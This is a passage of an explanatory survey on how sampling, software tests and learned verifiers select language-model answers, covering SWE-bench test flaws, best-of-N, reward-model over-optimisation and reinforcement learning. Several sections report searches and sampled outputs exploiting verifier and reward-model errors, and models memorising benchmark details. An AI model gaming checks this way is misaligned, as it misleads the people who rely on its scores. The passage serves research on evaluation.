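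A stronger model's wrong programs can pass the check more often even though fewer of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time and its wrong programs pass 31% of the time. About 5% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and its wrong programs pass only 1.5% of the time, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes so many more wrong programs. A plausible reason that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with model strength is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle. An f measured on one model may be far too low for its successor.

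### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored each right answer as 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer that passed the check, and scored zero when no answer passed.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why more attempts can then do harm. In the model, 58% of HumanEval problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula, a passing program is right 96% of the time on an easy problem but only 37% of the time on a hard one. The table is calculated from these figures.

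| Attempts allowed | Right | False positive | Nothing passed | Score if a false positive costs 1 | Score if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.43 | −0.41 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

The first attempt solves most of the easy problems. Later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes the check is more likely to be wrong than right. If a false positive does as much harm as a right answer does good, two attempts are best. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times, it is better not to try.

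A program that passes on an early attempt is therefore more likely to be right than one that passes later. In this model, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, and one that passes on the third only 42% of the time. For any single problem, the chance that a passing program is right is the same on every attempt, but two rejections suggest that the problem is hard.

The experiments gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem and simulated the search through them 1,000 times in different orders. When they set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When they set the harm lower, the best number was much higher for Code Llama and Command, whose share of false positives rose slowly with more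 attempts. They found no explanation for this difference. Their result is good evidence that the best number can be very small, but it does not establish a number for other models or tests.

### Weak tests in software benchmarks

Later studies found the same weakness in tests for much larger programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, each with the tests that developers wrote for their own fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for these issues and ran them on 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) by the 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

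One issue required a program to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, though they would fail if it were stored as a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another example, in which the developers' test checked the output of one function but not of a second one that the fix also had to change.

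The top agent's two scores give a rough value for f. If the stronger tests are correct, 37.8% of all its attempts were wrong, and 16.6% of all its attempts were wrong but passed the original tests. That makes f about 44%, far above the 5% in the example. This is an average over issues with very different tests, so it can't simply be used in the formula for any one issue.

Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 issues with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those issues were wrong. Yu and colleagues rejected passing patches on 251 issues. These studies used different agents, but some also searched for errors more thoroughly than others, and any such search can miss some.

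A patch can also do its job and still be unacceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to software they maintain. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR measured the AI patches against that baseline. On this measure, the AI patches' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. Some rejections were for bugs and others for poor code quality, so this gap does not measure f. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

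### Tests that reject right answers

The formula assumes that right answers always pass, but on some problems none do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

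Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether a check would ever reject every correct solution in practice, but this example comes close. More attempts help only if the model guesses the name or memorized it during training. OpenAI found signs of such memorization in all the leading models it tested.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has both kinds of fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents did so in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues looked for leniency directly and found more of it. On a sample of 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, their stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

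### How far better tests move the limit

Better tests can ease the limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe, but they make passing answers reliable on problems a model solves occasionally long before they do so on problems it almost never solves. When the chance p that a sampled answer is right is 0.01, reducing the chance f that a wrong answer passes from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the chance that a passing answer is right from 17% to 67%. When p is 0.0001, the same reduction raises it only from 0.2% to 2%.

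Better tests reject some answers that weaker tests accept. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* reports that pass rates fell by 15% when the EvalPlus project, which produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+, used 80 times as many tests. The kind of test also mattered on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues' first new tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points. The drop grew to 11.3 points when they added tests for lines of code that the first ones had not run, and to 14.6 points when they had GPT-5 write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them.

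At most 79% of the top agent's patches that passed the original tests were correct. Checking patches with the stronger tests would catch the errors that Yu and colleagues found, but nobody knows how many wrong patches would still pass.

GPT-5 wrote these stronger tests with access to the developers' correct fix, which a user with an unsolved problem doesn't have. Even so, the new tests for 53 of the 500 issues at first rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' version, and Yu and colleagues had to correct those tests. With those 53 issues excluded, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the original total.

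Without a correct fix to work from, a model has to derive the tests from the task description, and it may misread the description in the same way when writing both the tests and the program. *Verification Trap* (2026) deliberately creates such a case by inserting a false premise into a programming task, then compares tests written from the altered task with tests written from the original.

Checking programs with tests can be worse than not checking them if the tests and programs share a misunderstanding. If right answers pass with probability t and wrong answers pass with probability f, passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. Suppose half of a model's programs misread the task and the other half are right. If the tests contain the same misreading, they might accept 60% of the wrong programs and 20% of the right ones. A passing program would then be right only 25% of the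 time, compared with 50% for a program chosen at random.

Judging model-written tests requires running them on both correct and incorrect programs. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs them on several correct and several incorrect patches for each issue. An easier standard is that the tests fail on the original buggy program and pass on one reference fix. Tests that try only the input from the bug report can meet that standard, but they will also accept a patch that handles only that input.

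## Can a learned verifier find a rare right answer?

Most questions have no proof checker or test suite, so the next best option is a learned verifier, a model trained to judge attempts. A learned verifier can pick out a right answer that would lose a vote, and the best ones often do. But the rarer the right answer, the more accurate the verifier must be to find it, and verifiers tend to be least reliable on the problems where right answers are rare.

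### How a verifier learns to score

The simplest way to train a verifier is to label sampled solutions by their final answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school arithmetic problems and labelled a solution right if its final answer matched the key. They then trained a GPT-3 model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. This kind of model, called an outcome verifier, learns to approve faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number, because those solutions are also labelled right.

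A step verifier, also called a process reward model, scores every step of a solution. People can label the steps, but Snell and colleagues found that a verifier trained on published human labels was easy to exploit. They suspected that the labelled solutions, which came from GPT-4, differed too much from the PaLM 2 solutions they wanted to judge. They instead produced labels automatically by having the model finish the solution several times from each step. The step's score was the share of these attempts that reached the right answer, so a step from which 7 of 10 attempts succeeded scored 0.7.

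Both methods give the verifier little to learn from on the hardest problems. If p is one in a thousand, 100 sampled solutions contain no correct one 90% of the time. Step labels fail similarly, because a correct first step may still lead to the right answer only once in 500 tries. A few trial endings would then give that step a score of zero, the same as a wrong step.

A trained verifier can choose an answer by best-of-N or by a vote weighted by its scores. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose three attempts end in 84, the right answer, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and four end in 72 with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Best-of-N returns 84 because the highest-scoring attempt ends in it, but the weighted vote returns 72 because its scores add up to 1.9, compared with 1.8 for 84.

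### Why the top score is often a mistake

Suppose a verifier's scores for wrong attempts are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for right attempts have the same spread but an average of 2. The verifier will score a random right attempt above a random wrong one 92% of the time. But the highest score among 99 wrong attempts averages 2.5, so a single right attempt will usually score lower than at least one of them.

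| Attempts | One right, the rest wrong: right one scores highest | 1% of attempts right: best-of-N is right | 1% of attempts right: sound check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 32% | 27% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 90% | 100% |

The second column shows what happens to a single right answer as the number of wrong ones grows. In the third column, the number of right answers grows too, and accuracy rises, though far more slowly than with a sound verifier. With these distributions, very high scores go mostly to right answers, so noise in the scores makes sampling inefficient but not harmful.

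Sampling more attempts eventually lowers accuracy if the verifier scores some rare wrong answers above every right one. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, 0.1% are wrong but get the highest scores, and the rest are wrong and get the lowest scores. Best-of-N then picks a right answer 10% of the time with one attempt, 65% with 10 and 95% with 50. With more attempts, the sample is more likely to include a wrong answer with a top score, so accuracy falls to 90% with 100 attempts, 37% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000.

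Cobbe and colleagues saw this pattern in a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". But when the verifier chose among 100 attempts, the model did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

They also let the highest-scoring attempts vote on the answer. Three to five voters worked best with 100 attempts, and about 30 with 3,200. Voting lets the other top attempts outvote a single wrong attempt that fooled the verifier, but it also discards a right answer that appears only once.

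In another test, pairing a large solution-writing model with a small verifier worked much better than pairing a small model with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the verifier often relied on coarse clues rather than checking the solution thoroughly.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of this decline concern preferences between replies rather than right answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on preference labels from the gold model, chose the reply with the highest proxy score from n sampled replies, and measured its gold score. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell.

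They found that the gain in gold score from best-of-n follows

d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far best-of-n moves from the model's ordinary distribution of replies, and the coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

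The decline is slow because d grows slowly, from 1.9 at 100 attempts to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. If the gain peaked at 100 attempts, best-of-n would do as badly as a single random reply only at about five million attempts.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the highest gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

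Gao and colleagues also proved that if the proxy's errors were simple random noise, as in the table above, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average. Since the gold score fell, the errors must have had a different distribution or a systematic cause, such as the proxy overrating unusual replies.

### A limit for any selection method

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains why a verifier that is accurate on average can fail under best-of-N. Suppose the verifier's scores have an average squared error of ε² over the model's ordinary attempts. Best-of-N can return a given reply up to N times as often as the model writes it, so the average squared error on the replies it returns can be as high as Nε².

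For a problem whose answers are simply right or wrong, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the chance of returning a wrong answer is

1/(pN) + ε√N.

The first term covers the risk that none of the N samples is right, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers the verifier's mistakes and grows with N. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way on some problems. The best N therefore depends on p and ε, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem.

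They also prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss below about a quarter of ε/√p in the worst case. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, and accepts a share f of wrong attempts, then ε² is close to f when p is small. A useful guarantee therefore requires f to be well below p, the same condition that applies to imperfect software tests.

InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, chooses at random among attempts that score above a threshold, with higher-scoring attempts more likely to be chosen. A setting β limits how strongly it can favour any attempt. On GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall.

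This caution also limits how far the method can favour rare right answers. If scores run from 0 to 1, the method returns a reply at most about 1/β times as often as the model writes it. With β = 0.1, it returns a right answer with p = 0.001 only about 1% of the time, even if the verifier gives that answer the top score.

### Search and revision at five levels of difficulty

Snell and colleagues tested how well a step verifier works on problems of different difficulty. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from MATH, which they divided into five groups by the model's success rate. They fine-tuned the model separately to judge steps and to revise answers, because prompting alone did not make models of the time good at either.

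A step verifier can guide an attempt before it is finished. In beam search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4, for example, the model writes 16 first steps, and the system keeps the four with the highest scores. The model then writes four continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. A weighted vote chooses among the 16 results.

Beam search clearly beat choosing among complete attempts when the budget was small, but with larger budgets its advantage shrank and often reversed. A more elaborate search, which judged each step by having the model write a few steps beyond it, generally did worst for the same amount of compute. Snell and colleagues suspected that these searches were exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Some of the solutions the searches found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two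 steps long.

On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew from 4 to 256, but choosing among complete attempts did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently did better than choosing among complete attempts, probably because it guided the model to right answers it rarely reached on its own. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

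That failure is partly due to how the groups were defined, since the fifth group contains the problems the model solved least often. The result also doesn't show whether the verifier failed to select right answers or the samples contained none.

Snell and colleagues then compared independent attempts with revisions, in which the model sees its earlier answers and tries again. They trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They favored wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to correct mistakes rather than start over. Accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even past the four used in training. But the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions.

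Revising was slightly better overall than making the same number of independent attempts. Using the whole budget for revisions worked best on easy problems, while a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. This makes sense if an attempt at an easy problem is usually close to right, while a hard problem often needs a different approach.

Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, both for search (16 attempts instead of 64) and for revisions (64 instead of 256). The system could estimate difficulty without an answer key, from the verifier's average score. However, the estimate took 2,048 attempts per problem, which Snell and colleagues did not count in the comparison.

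Their last experiment asked whether it is better to spend compute on more attempts or on a larger model. They compared PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer at temperature zero. A model 14 times larger costs 14 times as much both to train and to run. If R is the number of tokens a model generates in use divided by the number it was trained on, the same total budget lets the smaller model use

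14 + 39/R

times as much compute per answer. That is about 258 times as much if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and 16 times if R is 22.

The smaller model with extra compute generally did better on easy problems, and on medium ones when R was low. On the hardest problems, the larger model's single answer was generally better, so pretraining a larger model helped where extra attempts and a verifier had achieved little. The models are old, and the larger one got no extra attempts, but the comparison accounts for the compute used by both options.

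### Combining many weak verifiers

Different verifiers make different mistakes, so a combination may be more accurate than any one of them. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues combined 33 open reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2026). Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy with very few labelled answers and gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers.

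Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all attempts are right, three verifiers make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong attempts. Verifiers A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 62%, and B and C 59%. If their accuracies are a, b and c, then A and B agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and the other pairs follow the same formula. Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 65% without an answer key. Weaver solves a more general version, using labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often attempts are right.

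Llama 3.3 70B made 100 attempts at each question.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| One leading reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
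| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, Weaver scored 25 points more than the vote and chose a right answer on 89% of the questions where at least one of the 100 attempts was right. More votes would not have produced a gain that large, so this is strong evidence that learned verifiers can overturn a common wrong answer. They could not help on the other 19% of the questions, where no attempt chose the right one of four options.

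The method depends on the verifiers making independent errors. If several of them approve the same wrong answers, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples. They also report that Weaver had trouble on the AIMO 2024 problems because so few of the attempts were right.

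### One right answer in sixteen

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) measured how often a verifier finds a right answer that appears only once or twice. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 16 attempts at each of 441 hard geometry problems, and a second Qwen model, trained on final answers, scored the attempts. A single attempt was right 24% of the time.

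Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the weighted vote rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%. The table groups the results by how many of the 16 attempts were right.

| Right attempts | Random choice | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one attempt was right, best-of-16 found it more than twice as often as a random choice would have, but still missed it 85% of the time. The weighted vote did slightly worse than chance, because a wrong answer that appeared several times could get a higher total score. When at least three attempts were right, the weighted vote was the better method. The best choice of method therefore depends on how many attempts are right, which a system can't know when it has to choose.

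The verifier looked better on a more common measure, scoring a right attempt above a wrong one about 82% of the time across all the problems. With normally distributed scores, a verifier that good would pick the one right attempt out of 16 about 35% of the time, not 15%. The gap is probably because the 82% includes comparisons between different problems, and a right attempt at an easy problem can easily outscore a wrong attempt at a hard one. These comparisons don't help in choosing among attempts at the same problem.

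On an older set of 184 hard problems, replacing the 7-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the weighted vote's accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, still well below the 79.4% coverage. Other changes helped on one set and hurt on another. These models are small, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how well the best current verifiers perform.

### Verifiers that reason before they judge

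The strongest case for better selection comes from verifiers that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical language in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching those scores.

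The verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgement in the reward. The second model's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate than before.

They then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs and to judge its own work. For the hardest problems, this model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. The system kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and had the model write a new proof from each pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds.

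Experts who marked the final proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs passed every check on all the problems it fully solved, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. It still struggled with the hardest olympiad problems.

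The results show that a model can judge proofs well enough to guide its own search to a solution. But the system also used the analyses to write better proofs, so we can't tell from these results how much selection contributed.

Repeated checking has the same limit as repeated voting. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it less than 4% of the time. But if the verifier is prone to the same error that produced the flaw, every check may miss it. Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks would also reject a sound proof nearly half the time, even if each check had only a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

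Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested selection more directly in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs of a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that it could barely solve. The same model then narrowed the proofs to 16 in a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, and judged each remaining proof 32 times. The system returned a correct proof in half of the runs, while a simpler selection method without the extra compute never did. On AIME 2025, the tournament and repeated judging together gave the right answer to every problem in all eight runs.

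Mahdavi and colleagues had less encouraging results on two harder problems from the same olympiad. They used GPT-5, a stronger model, to judge 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B, all of which had critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Taking a majority of five judgements or giving it a correct solution for comparison did not fix this. The proofs came from systems built to select their best output, so they may have been unusually convincing.

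High accuracy on a test set can also come from superficial clues. In one collection of graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues classified a proof as right if it contained a row of three hyphens and the problem did not contain the word "triangle", and as wrong otherwise. This rule was correct 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

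Training can reinforce such habits. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to judge proofs, it became much better at matching human marks. But on problems with numerical answers, the solutions it accepted were right about as often as before. They suspect it had mostly learned to recognise poor proof style, such as missing justifications.

### Is judging easier than solving?

The usual argument for learned verifiers is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains this by describing a solution as a path from the premises to the conclusion. Solving the problem requires finding a path among many dead ends, while checking a solution only requires confirming that each step is valid, so a model that cannot find the path may still be able to recognise it.

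The argument is most convincing when the solution contains everything needed to check it. A judge can easily substitute a proposed root back into an equation, and it can check a detailed proof line by line. The argument is much weaker for a bare final answer, which the judge may have to work out again, or for a proof that skips the difficult step.

A model may be far better at judging solutions than at finding them and still be unable to pick out a rare right one. For example, a model might solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts and reject 85% of wrong solutions, about as many as GPT-5 did on the two olympiad problems. Even if it accepts every right solution, it will also accept about 150 wrong ones for each right one.

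A model may also reach the right answer without sound reasoning for a judge to recognise. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine one derivation with the right answer for each of 195 geometry problems, without telling it which answers were right. It judged only 12 to be supported by the given facts and rejected 181. Some rejections may have been too strict, because the written description left out details of the figure, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. GPT-5.4 also examined a derivation with a wrong answer for each problem. It rated the right answer's derivation higher in 16 cases and lower in two, and gave both the same rating in the other 177.

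## What solves the problems that more samples do not?

When a model's attempts are never or very rarely correct, the remedy is to make correct attempts more likely by letting the model reason for longer or build on its earlier attempts, training it further, or using a better model.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A model has to get through a maze with ten forks. At each fork, it picks at random between a passage that leads to the next fork and one that is a dead end. A short attempt that can't turn back succeeds only if all ten choices are right, which happens once in 1,024 attempts on average. A longer attempt that can turn back at dead ends gets through after entering 15 passages on average, and 20 at most. With 20 forks, the long attempt's average doubles to 30 passages, while the average number of short attempts needed is squared, to about a million.

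Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025) prove that sequential reasoning has an exponential advantage over parallel sampling for certain problems about finding connections in a network. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more broadly that in some problems each step needs the result of the step before, so more parallel computation can't replace doing the steps in order.

The advantage of one long attempt depends on the model recognising dead ends. If every wrong passage led to more forks and looked just like the right one, the model would discover only at the end that it had gone wrong and would have to start again. One long attempt would then be little better than many short ones in a row.

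*Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. The ordinary models used methods such as voting, best-of-N with the model judging its own answers, and repeated revision. They fell well behind the reasoning models, even with very large amounts of compute. For example, Llama 3.3 70B did not match a version of the same model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Ordinary models were competitive only when compute was very limited.

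This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because learning from R1 changed what the model writes as well as how much. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also cut the chains of thought short, which made the answers much worse, but that may be because a model trained to write long chains does badly when they are interrupted. None of the methods used an outside check, so the results don't show which kind of model has the higher coverage.

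Early reasoning models, however, were not consistently more accurate when they wrote longer answers. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each question from QwQ, LIMO and several versions of R1, and sorted them by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, and on harder benchmarks they were sometimes less accurate. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones were shorter on average. That alone doesn't show that extra reasoning does harm, since a model may write more because it is stuck.

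Zeng and colleagues therefore removed the final answer from each attempt at an AIME problem, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and had the model continue, repeating this up to 40 times. The accuracy of QwQ and the smallest R1 model fell steadily, while LIMO and two larger R1 models improved at first and then fluctuated. The share of answers that changed from wrong to right stayed below 10%. For QwQ and R1, independent attempts gave higher coverage than revision.

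The two studies are compatible. When Zeng and colleagues varied the maximum length of an AIME answer, accuracy depended strongly on the limit up to about 16,000 tokens and much less beyond that. A model needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning, but these models gained little from being told to continue afterwards. In the maze, "Wait" is an instruction to turn back without any information about where the wrong turn was. Snell and colleagues got steadier gains from revision, but only after training a model specifically to revise.

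### Using what earlier attempts found

Feedback from a tool can supply the missing information. A test suite can show which input made a program fail, and Lean can show which proof step it could not verify. If a program could check each step of Epoch AI's ten-step problem separately, the model would need an average of about 20 tries at single steps instead of 1,024 tries at the whole problem. The feedback has to be reliable, though. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which revision beat best-of-N when the feedback was right more than 90% of the time.

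Failed attempts may also contain correct parts of a solution. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven attempts by an unnamed leading model at a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem he had written. The model started from scratch each time, used more than about 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and could run code. Only one attempt reached the right answer. The table shows how many of the ten wrong attempts found each of the seven steps in the official solution.

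| Step | Found fully | Found partly | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure in the problem | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive a set of related objects | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the conditions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
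| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the total | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A vote would have failed, because two attempts produced zero and only one produced the right answer. The model's confidence would not have helped either, since the correct attempt presented its answer as "our best guess" and every other attempt also expressed uncertainty.

Between them, the ten wrong attempts fully found four of the seven steps. Combining their work would have given a much better starting point than any of them had alone, but someone would still have had to complete steps 3, 5 and 7. (The counts are approximate. Naskręcki produced the analysis with an AI coding agent, and the overall scores it gives the attempts don't match its own step-by-step table.)

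In the best case, merging steps from several attempts could succeed far more often than picking one attempt. Suppose a solution has seven steps and each attempt finds each step half of the time, independently of the others. One attempt finds all seven with probability 1/128, so ten attempts have a 7.5% chance of including a complete solution. But the chance that every step appears in at least one of the ten attempts is 99.3%, so a model that could recognise the correct steps and fit them together would nearly always succeed. Real steps are less independent, because a model that misses step 3 may have no way to start on step 5.

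Two methods from 2025 use a language model to merge solutions. AggLM was trained by reinforcement learning to read several solutions and write a new one, and it was rewarded when the final answer was right. On some training problems most of the solutions were wrong, so copying the majority was not enough. Recursive self-aggregation repeats the merging. It starts with a set of independent solutions, has the model write an improved solution from each of many small groups of them, and uses the results as the next set.

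Whether repeated merging spreads a rare right answer depends on how often the model picks it over wrong ones. Suppose 1% of solutions are right and the model merges them in groups of four, so a group with a right solution nearly always has only one. If the model picked at random, it would keep the right solution a quarter of the time, and the share of right solutions would stay at 1%. If it keeps the right solution half of the time, the share nearly doubles in each early round and reaches about 13% after four rounds. If a common error is more convincing and the model keeps the right solution only 10% of the time, the share falls by more than half in each round.

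The starting set also has to contain a right solution or correct parts of one. If each of 16 starting solutions has a 1% chance of being right, all 16 are wrong 85% of the time. Merging can then succeed only by assembling a right solution from their correct parts, as in Naskręcki's example.

### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each training problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This improves the accuracy of a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

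Yang Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), they found that a trained model can solve fewer distinct problems than its base model when both get many attempts, and that this held across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common training method, and sampling 256 attempts at each test problem. The figures for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

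| Attempts per problem | Omni-MATH, base model | Omni-MATH, after training | MATH-500, base model | MATH-500, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 34.5% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 61.0% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 82.0% | 95.1% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 96.2% | 97.2% |

On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, training added 15 points with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model did slightly worse than the base model. That small loss could be chance, since there were only three training runs, and on MATH-500 coverage rose slightly. More importantly, the trained model's advantage nearly disappears as the number of attempts grows, which suggests that training mostly replaced extra attempts. On Omni-MATH, one attempt by the trained model was slightly better than four by the base model, and the four are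 useful only to someone who can tell which of them is right.

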